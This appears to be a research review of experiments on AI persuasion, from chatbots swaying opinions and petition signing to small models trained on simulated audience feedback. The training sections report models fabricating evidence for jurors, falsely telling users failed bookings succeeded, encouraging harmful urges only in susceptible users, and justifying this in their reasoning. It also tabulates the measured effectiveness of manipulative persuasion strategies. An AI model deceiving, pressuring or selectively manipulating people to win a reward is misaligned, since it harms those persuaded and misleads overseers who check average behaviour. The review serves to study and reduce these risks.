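| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

On average, the information prompt made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop for OpenAI's models is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

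One possible explanation is that GPT-5 made unusually many calls to action under the plain prompt, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative that week. Across 4,790 conversations, calls to action were associated with the largest changes of opinion, and sources and numbers with almost none. Admitting uncertainty or trade-offs was associated with smaller changes. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the person has started to agree, so the change of opinion could have caused the call to action. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their results.

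Better evidence that volume matters comes from an experiment that slowed the chatbot down. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, set AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It no longer had an advantage over the debaters, who had by then received coaching against it.

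Shorter messages contain less of everything, including stories and sympathy, but these mainly lost information. People's ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well the other side understood them fell by about 7. Coaching had led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation without clearly making them more persuasive. But at 0.3 points per claim, the expected gain was only about half a point, too small for the experiment to detect.

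The best-supported explanation of how chatbots change political opinions is that they provide a lot of information, but this doesn't hold for every model. Training a system to change opinions could lead it to use more facts or fewer, depending on the model it started from.

### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, chatbots tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to the petition's website and submitted a name and email address. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

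Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any mixture of the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
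| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a pledge, in small steps | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting having done nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
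| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

Issue information was among the best strategies for changing people's opinions of the petition but the worst for getting signatures. Emotional activation did no better than several unemotional strategies. The overall average implies that the four strategies in the middle of the table raised signing by about 19 points on average. With 1,000 people per strategy, differences of less than about four points could easily be chance, so the ranking of those four means little. Even the weakest strategy did far better than no persuasion.

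Across conditions, effects on opinion and on signing were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). But these correlations are based on only 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, too few to rule out even a fairly strong link. It is more telling that conditions in which people said they had learned more produced larger changes of opinion in both experiments (r = 0.87 and 0.85), but no more signatures.

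Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. Supporters of electoral reform don't need more facts about it, but may not have got around to signing anything. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where chatbots arguing for a candidate raised the stated likelihood of voting among that candidate's supporters by 2 to 3 points. The vaccine reminders in the previous section worked in much the same way, by getting willing people to act.

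Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize how little the strategies differed in their effect on signing. But those differences matter more when signing is the reward used to train a chatbot. Under the weak penalty used in earlier examples (β = 0.01), a gap of 7.5 points would multiply the ratio of combined to issue-information messages by about 1,800. Detecting a gap that size takes at most about 700 people per strategy. A campaign that trained its chatbot on signatures could therefore eliminate factual argument fairly quickly, though for only a modest gain. It would be much less clear what should replace the facts, because the best single strategies had such similar effects.

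Some of the likely replacements are harmless. Helping people plan when to sign or visit a clinic resembles the CVS text that suggested a day, time and pharmacy. Commitment escalation is more questionable, since it is meant to make refusing feel inconsistent with what the person has just said. Under the hidden-influence account, both the factual and the emotional conversations are suspect, because the researchers told every chatbot not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

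An AI that uses facts can have a large effect on what people do when the facts are about the action itself. In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, using facts about what a donation achieves. It raised donations by 17.2% of the bonus, compared with 6.4% for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. But the experiment didn't compare using facts with any other AI strategy. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for arousing emotion, securing commitments and helping them plan, though the researchers hadn't told it to do any of these.

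### Manipulative techniques and their results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, counted how often a chatbot used manipulative techniques, which none of the experiments above did. Its nine studies tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India.

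One group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to use specific manipulative techniques. A second group's chatbot had a side to argue for, but also an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation. The third group read a set of cards that favored one side. The researchers looked for eight "cues":

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging another group ("othering")
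- casting doubt on the news or other people around the person
- casting doubt on the person's own perceptions
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot, which had not been told to. The table shows how people in the three groups responded. Each "switched" row covers only people who had started on the other side.

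| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a side to argue | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Switched preferred investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested their own bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

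On policy, the chatbot told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often but didn't change significantly more minds or gain significantly more signatures. This suggests that most of the chatbots' advantage over the cards came from something other than these cues. But each group's result averages over all eight techniques, so some could have helped while others hurt.

Akbulut and colleagues found that in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action it promoted. Where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people's surroundings, they were more likely to change their beliefs. These results do not establish that a system trained on uptake would learn to avoid fear and stir up hostility instead.

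That conclusion would be premature, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the individual cues. A chatbot may resort to guilt when someone keeps refusing, in which case the resistance caused the guilt appeal. Some policies may also be both easier to argue for and more likely to prompt attacks on an out-group. The researchers tested many pairs of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some links could be due to chance. Another language model identified the cues. It did well on clear examples but agreed with human judges on only 57% of hard cases.

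The definition of a fear appeal here covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, so the results don't apply to an accurate warning about measles. They also don't contradict the petition experiments, in which researchers randomly assigned emotional activation and found that it clearly increased signing compared with a neutral conversation.

### Health

Chatbots had the least effect in health, but they were also compared with stronger material there. The cards in the supplement study included invented reviews from a focus group and were more persuasive than the cards on policies or investments. Participants also found the health chatbots repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it stick closely to the information it had.

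Health was also the only subject on which the instruction to manipulate clearly changed how many people switched sides. Among those who initially preferred the other supplement, 55% switched after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 41% for the ordinary one. The reason isn't clear, since nobody counted cues in these conversations. The instruction may have just produced a livelier chatbot, as participants rated it more knowledgeable and engaging. Few people acted on the change, with only about one in ten giving up bonus money for a trial of the supplement, whichever group they were in.

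Broader evidence gives little reason to expect AI messengers to have a special advantage in health campaigns. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people. AI influenced attitudes and behavior about as well as human communicators did, but it influenced intentions less. AI had more effect than humans on behavior in one-way formats such as newscasts, but not in live chats. A health agency that judged its AI messages by stated intentions could therefore reject some that work.

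These experiments did not measure vaccination, which Hackenburg and colleagues list among the higher-stakes behaviors that researchers should test next. The petition results are probably a reasonable guide for patients who already want a shot, since they also need to get around to it. Parents who distrust a vaccine are more like the people who opposed a petition, and facts may matter more to them. In both cases, the clinic first has to get people talking. Participants in these experiments were paid for their time, while most of the UCLA patients who got a link to a short video never opened it.

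### What happens when the chatbot has to tell the truth

A health agency could respond to the accuracy problem by telling its chatbot to say only true things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how this affects persuasion. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, they asked each person to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. The first experiment used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Changes in belief are on a 100-point scale.

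| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the truth instruction, the chatbot promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, and the standard safeguards made almost no difference. The instruction cut its effectiveness at promoting them by roughly two-thirds, while debunking stayed about as effective as before. The instruction should therefore make an agency's messages little less persuasive when its case is true and well supported, such as the case for the safety of the measles vaccine. It would weaken them more when the case depends on overstating the evidence.

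The instruction worked partly because in about 15% of conversations the chatbot no longer argued for the theory, and in many of these it ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as the standard version. Its remaining effect came largely from misleading people with true statements, a practice called paltering. The chatbot could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. The one-sided flu statistics in the second section mislead in the same way, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find no errors.

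An agency also can't assume that a newer model will refuse to mislead. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When arguing for a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time, Grok 4 82% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%, and all three substantially raised belief. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The experiments instructed all of these systems through prompts and didn't test whether an instruction to be truthful would still work after training that rewarded the system only for changing minds.

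The fourth experiment found another gap between belief and action. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by only about 9 percentage points, even though belief had risen by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

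### Is persuasion by dense facts good news?

Some researchers find these results encouraging. Vargiu and Nai conclude that "civility and facts still matter", at least when they come from an AI. David Rand, who worked on the studies by Lin, Costello and Hackenburg and their colleagues, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". If people respond to reasons, a sender with the better case has an advantage, and training a system to change minds rewards it to some extent for giving reasons. In their work on debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed if it is more accurate than the human persuasion it replaces. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

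Argyle is more worried in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. Democratic persuasion is supposed to let the better argument win, which requires reliable information about many positions. A chatbot working for one side supplies information about one position, and some of it is wrong. Costello and colleagues call the mechanism "truth-blind" from the listener's side, because people respond to things that look like facts and can't check them during the conversation. In their first experiment, people who heard the chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory gave its arguments higher ratings for strength than people who heard it argue against one.

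The pessimists have the stronger case about how this persuasion works. In the debating study, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Nobody can weigh evidence that fast, so people must be relying partly on how much evidence there seems to be. This mental shortcut, like trusting a doctor, is reasonable only if the source is reliable, and rewarding an AI for changing minds does not make it reliable.

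The optimists may still be right about the results in some cases. A worried parent who hears 30 accurate facts about a vaccine, including its side effects, is probably better informed afterwards, even without checking any of them. These experiments mostly relied on people's own reports of how much they had learned, which can't distinguish that parent from one who heard 30 facts chosen to leave out the side effects. Quizzing both parents on the side effects would show the difference.

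## Experiments that train language models on audience feedback

Researchers told most of the chatbots in the last section which tactics to use, so those experiments reveal little about drift toward manipulation. A direct test is to reward a model only for the response it gets, then compare the messages it writes before and after training. Three teams have done this with small language models. One rewarded thumbs-up ratings, another rewarded votes, sales and likes, and the third rewarded changes of belief. All three found that training increased some kind of dishonesty or pressure. A weakness of all three studies is that other language models played the users, voters and jurors whose responses set the reward.

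### Training on a thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with enough safety training that it almost always behaved well. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and after each round of training on these ratings, the updated model talked to a new set of users. The conversations covered four situations:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes to be encouraged.
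- A user asks for help booking a trip. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see that.
- A user is undecided about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question whose wording gives away an opinion.

Within a few rounds of training, the model learned what each audience rewarded. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with political views, however extreme. With the undecided users, it left out the bad consequences.

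That last result is the closest to a health message, but it depends on a simulation that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Simulated users who went ahead with the harmful activity enjoyed it and gave higher ratings to whatever the chatbot said next, so the model received more reward for getting them to go ahead. Early ratings are also a problem outside the simulation, because a patient who has just agreed to start a new pill hasn't had any side effects yet.

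In the therapy conversations, the researchers also tested a population in which only a few users rewarded harmful encouragement. Those users' background descriptions hinted at this, for example by implying that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Software that sends reminders could similarly learn to text an anxious mother at three in the morning while sending everyone else ordinary reminders.

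Checking the model's average behavior would probably miss this, because a random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with susceptible users. Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't necessarily help. When Williams and colleagues had the model reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

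### Votes, sales and likes

A thumbs-up measures satisfaction rather than uptake. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used rewards closer to those of a real campaign. They had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write statements for congressional candidates, sales pitches for electronics, and social media posts about news stories. For each candidate, product or story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people picked the one they would vote for, buy or like. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning versions. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the candidate's biography, the product description or the article.

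After training, Qwen's campaign statements beat the untrained model's 52 to 53% of the time, and Llama's did so 54 to 55% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of problem, and the table shows the percentage of messages in which it found each one.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
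| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Unsupported numbers in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

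El and Zou call the unsupported numbers "disinformation". GPT-4o flagged any figure that wasn't in the source, even if it was true, and did not flag false claims that contained no figures. In one post about a bombing, a trained model gave the death toll as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78.

The paper's most striking result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. An increase that large is very unlikely to be chance, but disinformation in Llama's posts fell. Presumably the simulated audience preferred Llama's posts without the extra figures, or liked something else about the posts that lacked them. Many of the other changes are too small to support firm conclusions. Misrepresentations in Qwen's sales pitches rose from about 9 to 15, and even the increase in its populist language is not statistically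 significant if each statement counts as a separate observation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, which helps show which changes are real. The first consisted of characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The profiles in the second gave only age, sex, education level, income and whether the person lived in the city or the country. Populist language increased again for both models and both kinds of training. So did misrepresentation in sales pitches, though it stayed rare. Unsupported numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

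The drift toward populist language is therefore the most reliable one in this study, which used GPT-4o to check for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described the candidate as fighting "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

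The share of Qwen's statements that were populist rose modestly, from 26.7 to 30.0%, after El and Zou's single round of training. Picking the better of two drafts would produce that increase if populist statements beat others about 58% of the time. At that win rate, ten rounds would raise the share to about two-thirds, assuming that the model copies the winners perfectly and the audience never tires of them.

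They also tested some of the sales pitches on people. For 49 products, 38 participants compared a description Llama wrote before training with one it wrote after, and said which would make them more likely to buy. Participants picked the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same as its 55.9% success rate with the simulated audience. So a model trained on simulated customers can write descriptions that real people prefer.

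But the test doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation, so the 49 pairs probably included one or two misleading ones. Something else, perhaps livelier writing, must account for nearly all of the improvement, and a seller who discarded the misleading pitches would have lost very little of it.

### Rewarding a change of belief

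The largest changes came from an experiment that rewarded belief shift, the change in how strongly the audience believed something. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a numbered list of evidence, so a judge model could check the prosecutor's claims against it. This made fabrications easier to identify than in an ordinary debate.

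The prosecutor had three turns to argue for a conviction. After each one, a larger model playing the juror gave its probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the total rise in this probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Some jurors started at 50%, while "stubborn" ones started at 10% and were told to demand overwhelming evidence. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but the reward did not penalize dishonesty. The penalty for straying from the starting model was 0.01, the same as the weak penalty in the clinic example.

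Before training, the smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, moved stubborn jurors by 49 percentage points, and the 8-billion model moved them by 37. After 100 steps of training, both moved them by 86. Wei and colleagues also counted how many of 11 misaligned strategies a model used per trial, including lies, distortions and various kinds of coercion. That number rose by more than 25% after training, and fabrications more than quadrupled. With stubborn jurors, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one theft case, the trained model told the juror about a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, although the Old Bailey heard the case before 1914, when surveillance video did not exist.

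By the end of training, nearly all arguments to stubborn jurors contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of arguments to neutral jurors. If vaccine messages work the same way, training will favor fabrication most strongly in messages to hesitant parents.

The models also fabricated more in conversations unlike the ones they had trained on. In one test, they played a nutritionist persuading a patient to change habits to have more energy. They were given up to five statements, about protein, carbohydrates, herbal tea, exercise and water, three of which were true. The trained models made substantially more unsupported claims than the originals. In the 8-billion-parameter model, fabrications outside the courtroom more than doubled. The test had only 28 versions of the conversation, and the judge model's rules counted any specific figure missing from the given statements as a fabrication, which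 could have included sound advice about how much water to drink. Still, it is worrying that training on criminal trials changed nutrition advice at all.

Wei and colleagues showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. The longer a model had trained, the more of these claims it labeled true, so some of the fabrications weren't lies in the ordinary sense. The model also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of its argument to the juror than when asked separately. By the end of training, it somewhat resembled Sunstein's confabulator, who fills gaps with falsehoods without knowing it.

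### More emotional, or less true?

All three studies looked mainly for harmful behavior and didn't set out to measure the shares of evidence, narrative and emotional appeals before and after training. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing which appeals were rewarded most. They collected 8,800 arguments written to stubborn jurors under different instructions, some of which allowed only one strategy. They noted which of 42 strategies each argument used and calculated how closely each strategy was associated with a higher final probability of guilt. Before calculating this, they subtracted the averages for each case and for each combination of model and prompt, because some cases are easier to win and some models and prompts are more persuasive whatever they argue.

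Three of the strategies most closely associated with success were misaligned:

- false information, which means inventing evidence
- misrepresentation, which means distorting evidence that is on the list
- "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to conclude, for example that the probability of guilt is now over 90%

Training had increased these three more than any others on the misaligned list. But logical appeals were also associated with larger belief shifts, as was anchoring, which gives people an early reference point for later judgments. Wei and colleagues don't single out emotional appeals or storytelling as successes or failures. The juror rewarded both sound and false arguments, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

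Correlations like these can't prove that the lies worked, and they could even understate the effect, because the models may fabricate mostly when they are failing to persuade, just as the chatbots may have turned to guilt when people resisted. In the theft case, the model invented the confession after seeing that the juror was only 45% convinced.

The researchers did not count 31 strategies they considered acceptable as misaligned, including appeals to fear and guilt, personal stories, scarcity and time pressure. The reported increase of more than 25% therefore can't be an increase in emotional appeals, and a model could have become much more emotional without affecting that figure.

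These experiments suggest that training on audience feedback mainly leads models to make false statements and pressure people. The best evidence that it also makes them more emotional is the increase in populist language that El and Zou found, which was a few percentage points at most. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the therapy chatbot's encouragement may count as an emotional appeal, but the model became less truthful, and not noticeably more emotional, when it falsely confirmed bookings and left out health risks.

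The tasks may explain much of this. Jurors are supposed to respond to evidence, so a prosecutor that has run out of real evidence does better by inventing some than by telling a touching story. Voters choosing between two short statements have less reason to care about evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they selected chatbot replies with a reward model trained on real people's changes of opinion. The selected replies contained more factual claims and slightly more errors.

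### How far to trust a simulated audience

The experiment with the largest drift also had the most gullible audience. The juror couldn't see the list of evidence and was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, so it had no reason to question surveillance video from before 1914. El and Zou point out that real people can use outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, so training on human responses might produce fewer fabrications. Patients might catch a false claim about their clinic's hours, but few know how many unvaccinated people in their county went to hospital last winter, so they would be little better than the juror at catching an invented figure.

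Belief coercion might work even less well on people. One of the trained prosecutor's typical lines was "I urge you to update your belief". Developers train language models to follow instructions, and this line is close to one. A parent who got the same sentence in a text message about measles would probably find it strange.

A simulated audience could pass a check for sensible behavior and still reward strange messages once training begins. In the study by Cheng and You, people found the simulated audience's reactions to DeepSeek-R1 mostly reasonable, but the researchers hadn't trained that large model to persuade the audience. Training pushes a model toward messages that the audience overrates, and these may be rare in an ordinary sample.

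Some evidence suggests that models learn more than the quirks of one audience. Cheng and You's trained model, which had only 3 billion parameters, was also more persuasive with simulated audiences that weren't used in its training. Wei and colleagues saw similar patterns when they replaced their juror with a model from another company, DeepSeek. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

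Simulations also provide feedback that would be very hard to collect from patients. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that probes the simulated listener's belief during the conversation and uses the result to reward the persuader. This gives developers a strong reason to keep using simulated audiences, but it also makes the simulation's realism more important.

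One study trained a model on real people's changes of belief and then tested the result on other people. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started with a small Llama model and trained it in three stages:

1. They trained it on text from conspiracy websites, because it would otherwise refuse requests to be more persuasive.
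2. They trained it to imitate persuasive arguments.
3. They gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other, and trained it to prefer the more successful one.

The researchers then gave 835 Americans texts on ten political questions, written by one of these versions or by GPT-4, or a neutral text. The model was more persuasive after the second stage than after the first (d = 0.30). The third stage, the only one that rewarded success with an audience, added almost nothing (d = 0.03). GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, so the test may have been hard.

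In the simulated trials, by contrast, the same kind of reward roughly doubled the models' effect on stubborn jurors. Real people's reactions are much noisier, and a reward that barely improves persuasion probably doesn't make a model much more likely to lie either. The study used only one small model and one method of learning from the pairs, though, so more data or a stronger method might improve persuasion more. Still, using human feedback doesn't rule out the problem. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback could teach models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions.

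The judges are another weak point. In the Old Bailey experiments, the same model played the juror and identified the misaligned strategies. Computer science students reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them. However, the students were reviewing answers the model had already given, which makes agreement more likely. Their sample also included no conversations from the models trained on belief shift alone, which produced the main result.

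Finally, all the models these teams trained are small by current standards. Larger models still had the problem within the range they tested. Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues found it in a Qwen model with 14 billion. A much larger model might fabricate less because it can draw on more true facts, but it might also fabricate more convincingly.

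### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be honest. Costello and colleagues showed that this works quite well on a chatbot that hasn't been trained to persuade, but left open whether the effect would survive such training. In the Old Bailey experiments, Wei and colleagues gave their models a full list of permitted and forbidden strategies. Before training, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but the effect mostly disappeared once the models were trained on belief shift. In some cases, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its argument to the juror.

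Showing the models good examples helped more at first. Before rewarding them for shifting people's beliefs, the researchers trained them on 614 arguments that contained no misaligned strategies. When GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote these arguments, misaligned strategies fell by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger one. Much of this improvement also disappeared during the later training, although these models stayed somewhat more honest than the others.

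Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot kept encouraging harmful behavior. But it scored better on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also used a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, so that the chatbots would not be trained on harmful replies that users had given a thumbs-up. This often helped, but the booking chatbot switched from claiming that failed bookings had gone through to trying to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge often failed to flag this as harmful, and users would find it harder to detect than a missing ticket.

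Because the prosecutor models had become worse at recognizing their own fabrications, Wei and colleagues trained them to recognize false evidence while also rewarding them for belief shift. The models became almost perfect at recognizing false evidence, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. They still made claims they could recognize as false when the reward favored doing so.

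Changing the reward worked best. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the judge found in a conversation, which is as much as the model would gain by raising the juror's belief by 30 percentage points. The table shows the effect after 200 training steps, with the list of permitted and forbidden strategies still in the instructions.

| Training | Model | Change in misaligned strategies | Change in belief shift |
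|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Qwen, 4 billion | −57% | +27% |
| | Qwen, 8 billion | −55% | +26% |
| Penalty, after examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen, 4 billion | −72% | +31% |
| | Qwen, 8 billion | −61% | +49% |

With both the examples and the penalty, these small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.5, a much more advanced OpenAI model. They became more persuasive and more honest at the same time, so the two goals aren't completely opposed. But belief shift had risen more without the penalty and with simpler instructions, by 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger one. An organization that cares only about results would have to give up much of that gain to train its models this way.

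The penalty was better at removing coercion than at removing lies and distortions. This is a drawback for health messages, which are more likely to contain a wrong figure than a threat. Health messages may also be harder to check than the trials, since a campaign rarely has a complete numbered list of the claims it may make.

A penalty can also teach a model to avoid detection, especially when the same judge assigns the penalties and counts the remaining violations. The small human check included conversations from models halfway through their training with the penalty, and the reviewers rarely disagreed with the judge, so the models probably hadn't just learned to fool it.

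## What trained and tested messages look like in real use

The models that learned to fabricate evidence wrote their own messages and learned from simulated audiences. Health researchers have mostly used software that learns from what real patients do and can only choose among messages people have already written. In one trial published in 2024, the software increasingly chose facts about the benefits of walking. In another published that year, it chose warnings less often over time. Political campaigns test messages on far more people, and the results look much worse.

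### Rewarding steps

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial that encouraged people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. A phone app counted everyone's steps. One group got only a weekly text asking about their mood. A second group also got up to two randomly chosen texts a day, one giving feedback on their steps and one meant to motivate them. The third group's daily texts came from the same bank of messages, but a contextual bandit chose which kinds to send and when.

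Each morning, the bandit estimated which kinds of message would get each person to walk the most that day. It used the person's recent steps and messages, along with details such as age, gender and depression score. Like the Botswana trial of clinic reminders, it used Thompson sampling, so it mostly sent what seemed likely to work but kept trying the alternatives. The table shows how often it sent each kind of motivational message.

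| Motivational message | Example | Picked at random | Picked by the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of walking | "Doing more physical activity can help reduce feelings of fatigue" | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Opportunities to walk | A suggestion to visit a local park | 25.2% | 34.2% |
| Confidence | A reminder that the person has managed healthy changes in the past | 25.6% | 19.3% |
| No message | | 24.3% | 9.3% |

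The bandit sent a message on more days, which explains part of the change, but the mix of messages changed too. Messages about benefits made up 41% of the motivational messages sent with the bandit and 33% of those sent with random selection. For confidence-building messages, the shares were 21% and 34%. The mix of feedback texts also shifted. The bandit relied more on texts that only reported the number of steps and slightly less on texts that added praise or criticism, such as "Great job!" or "You can do better!"

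A system rewarded for real behavior therefore shifted toward evidence appeals and practical suggestions, and away from the messages closest to an emotional appeal. It's less clear that the facts worked better. The differences in how often it sent each type of message are far too large to be explained by random selection, but they come from a single run of software that apparently pooled data across patients. If people happened to walk more after the first few messages about benefits, the bandit would have sent more of those. Daily step counts vary so much that correcting this early mistake could take a long time.

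By the end of the study, people in the bandit algorithm group were walking an estimated 606 more steps a day than at the start, a rise of 19%. The rise was 59 steps for people sent random messages and 136 for those sent no daily messages. If these figures are right, daily texts did nothing by themselves, and the gain came from choosing them well, timing them well or sending more of them.

There are three reasons for caution. The researchers planned for 276 participants but could analyze only 168. On the first day, the bandit's group averaged 2,277 steps, while the other two groups averaged about 3,500 and 3,700, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal after a low start. The analysis also allowed people to differ in starting level but not in trend, which tends to make a difference between groups' trends look more certain than it is.

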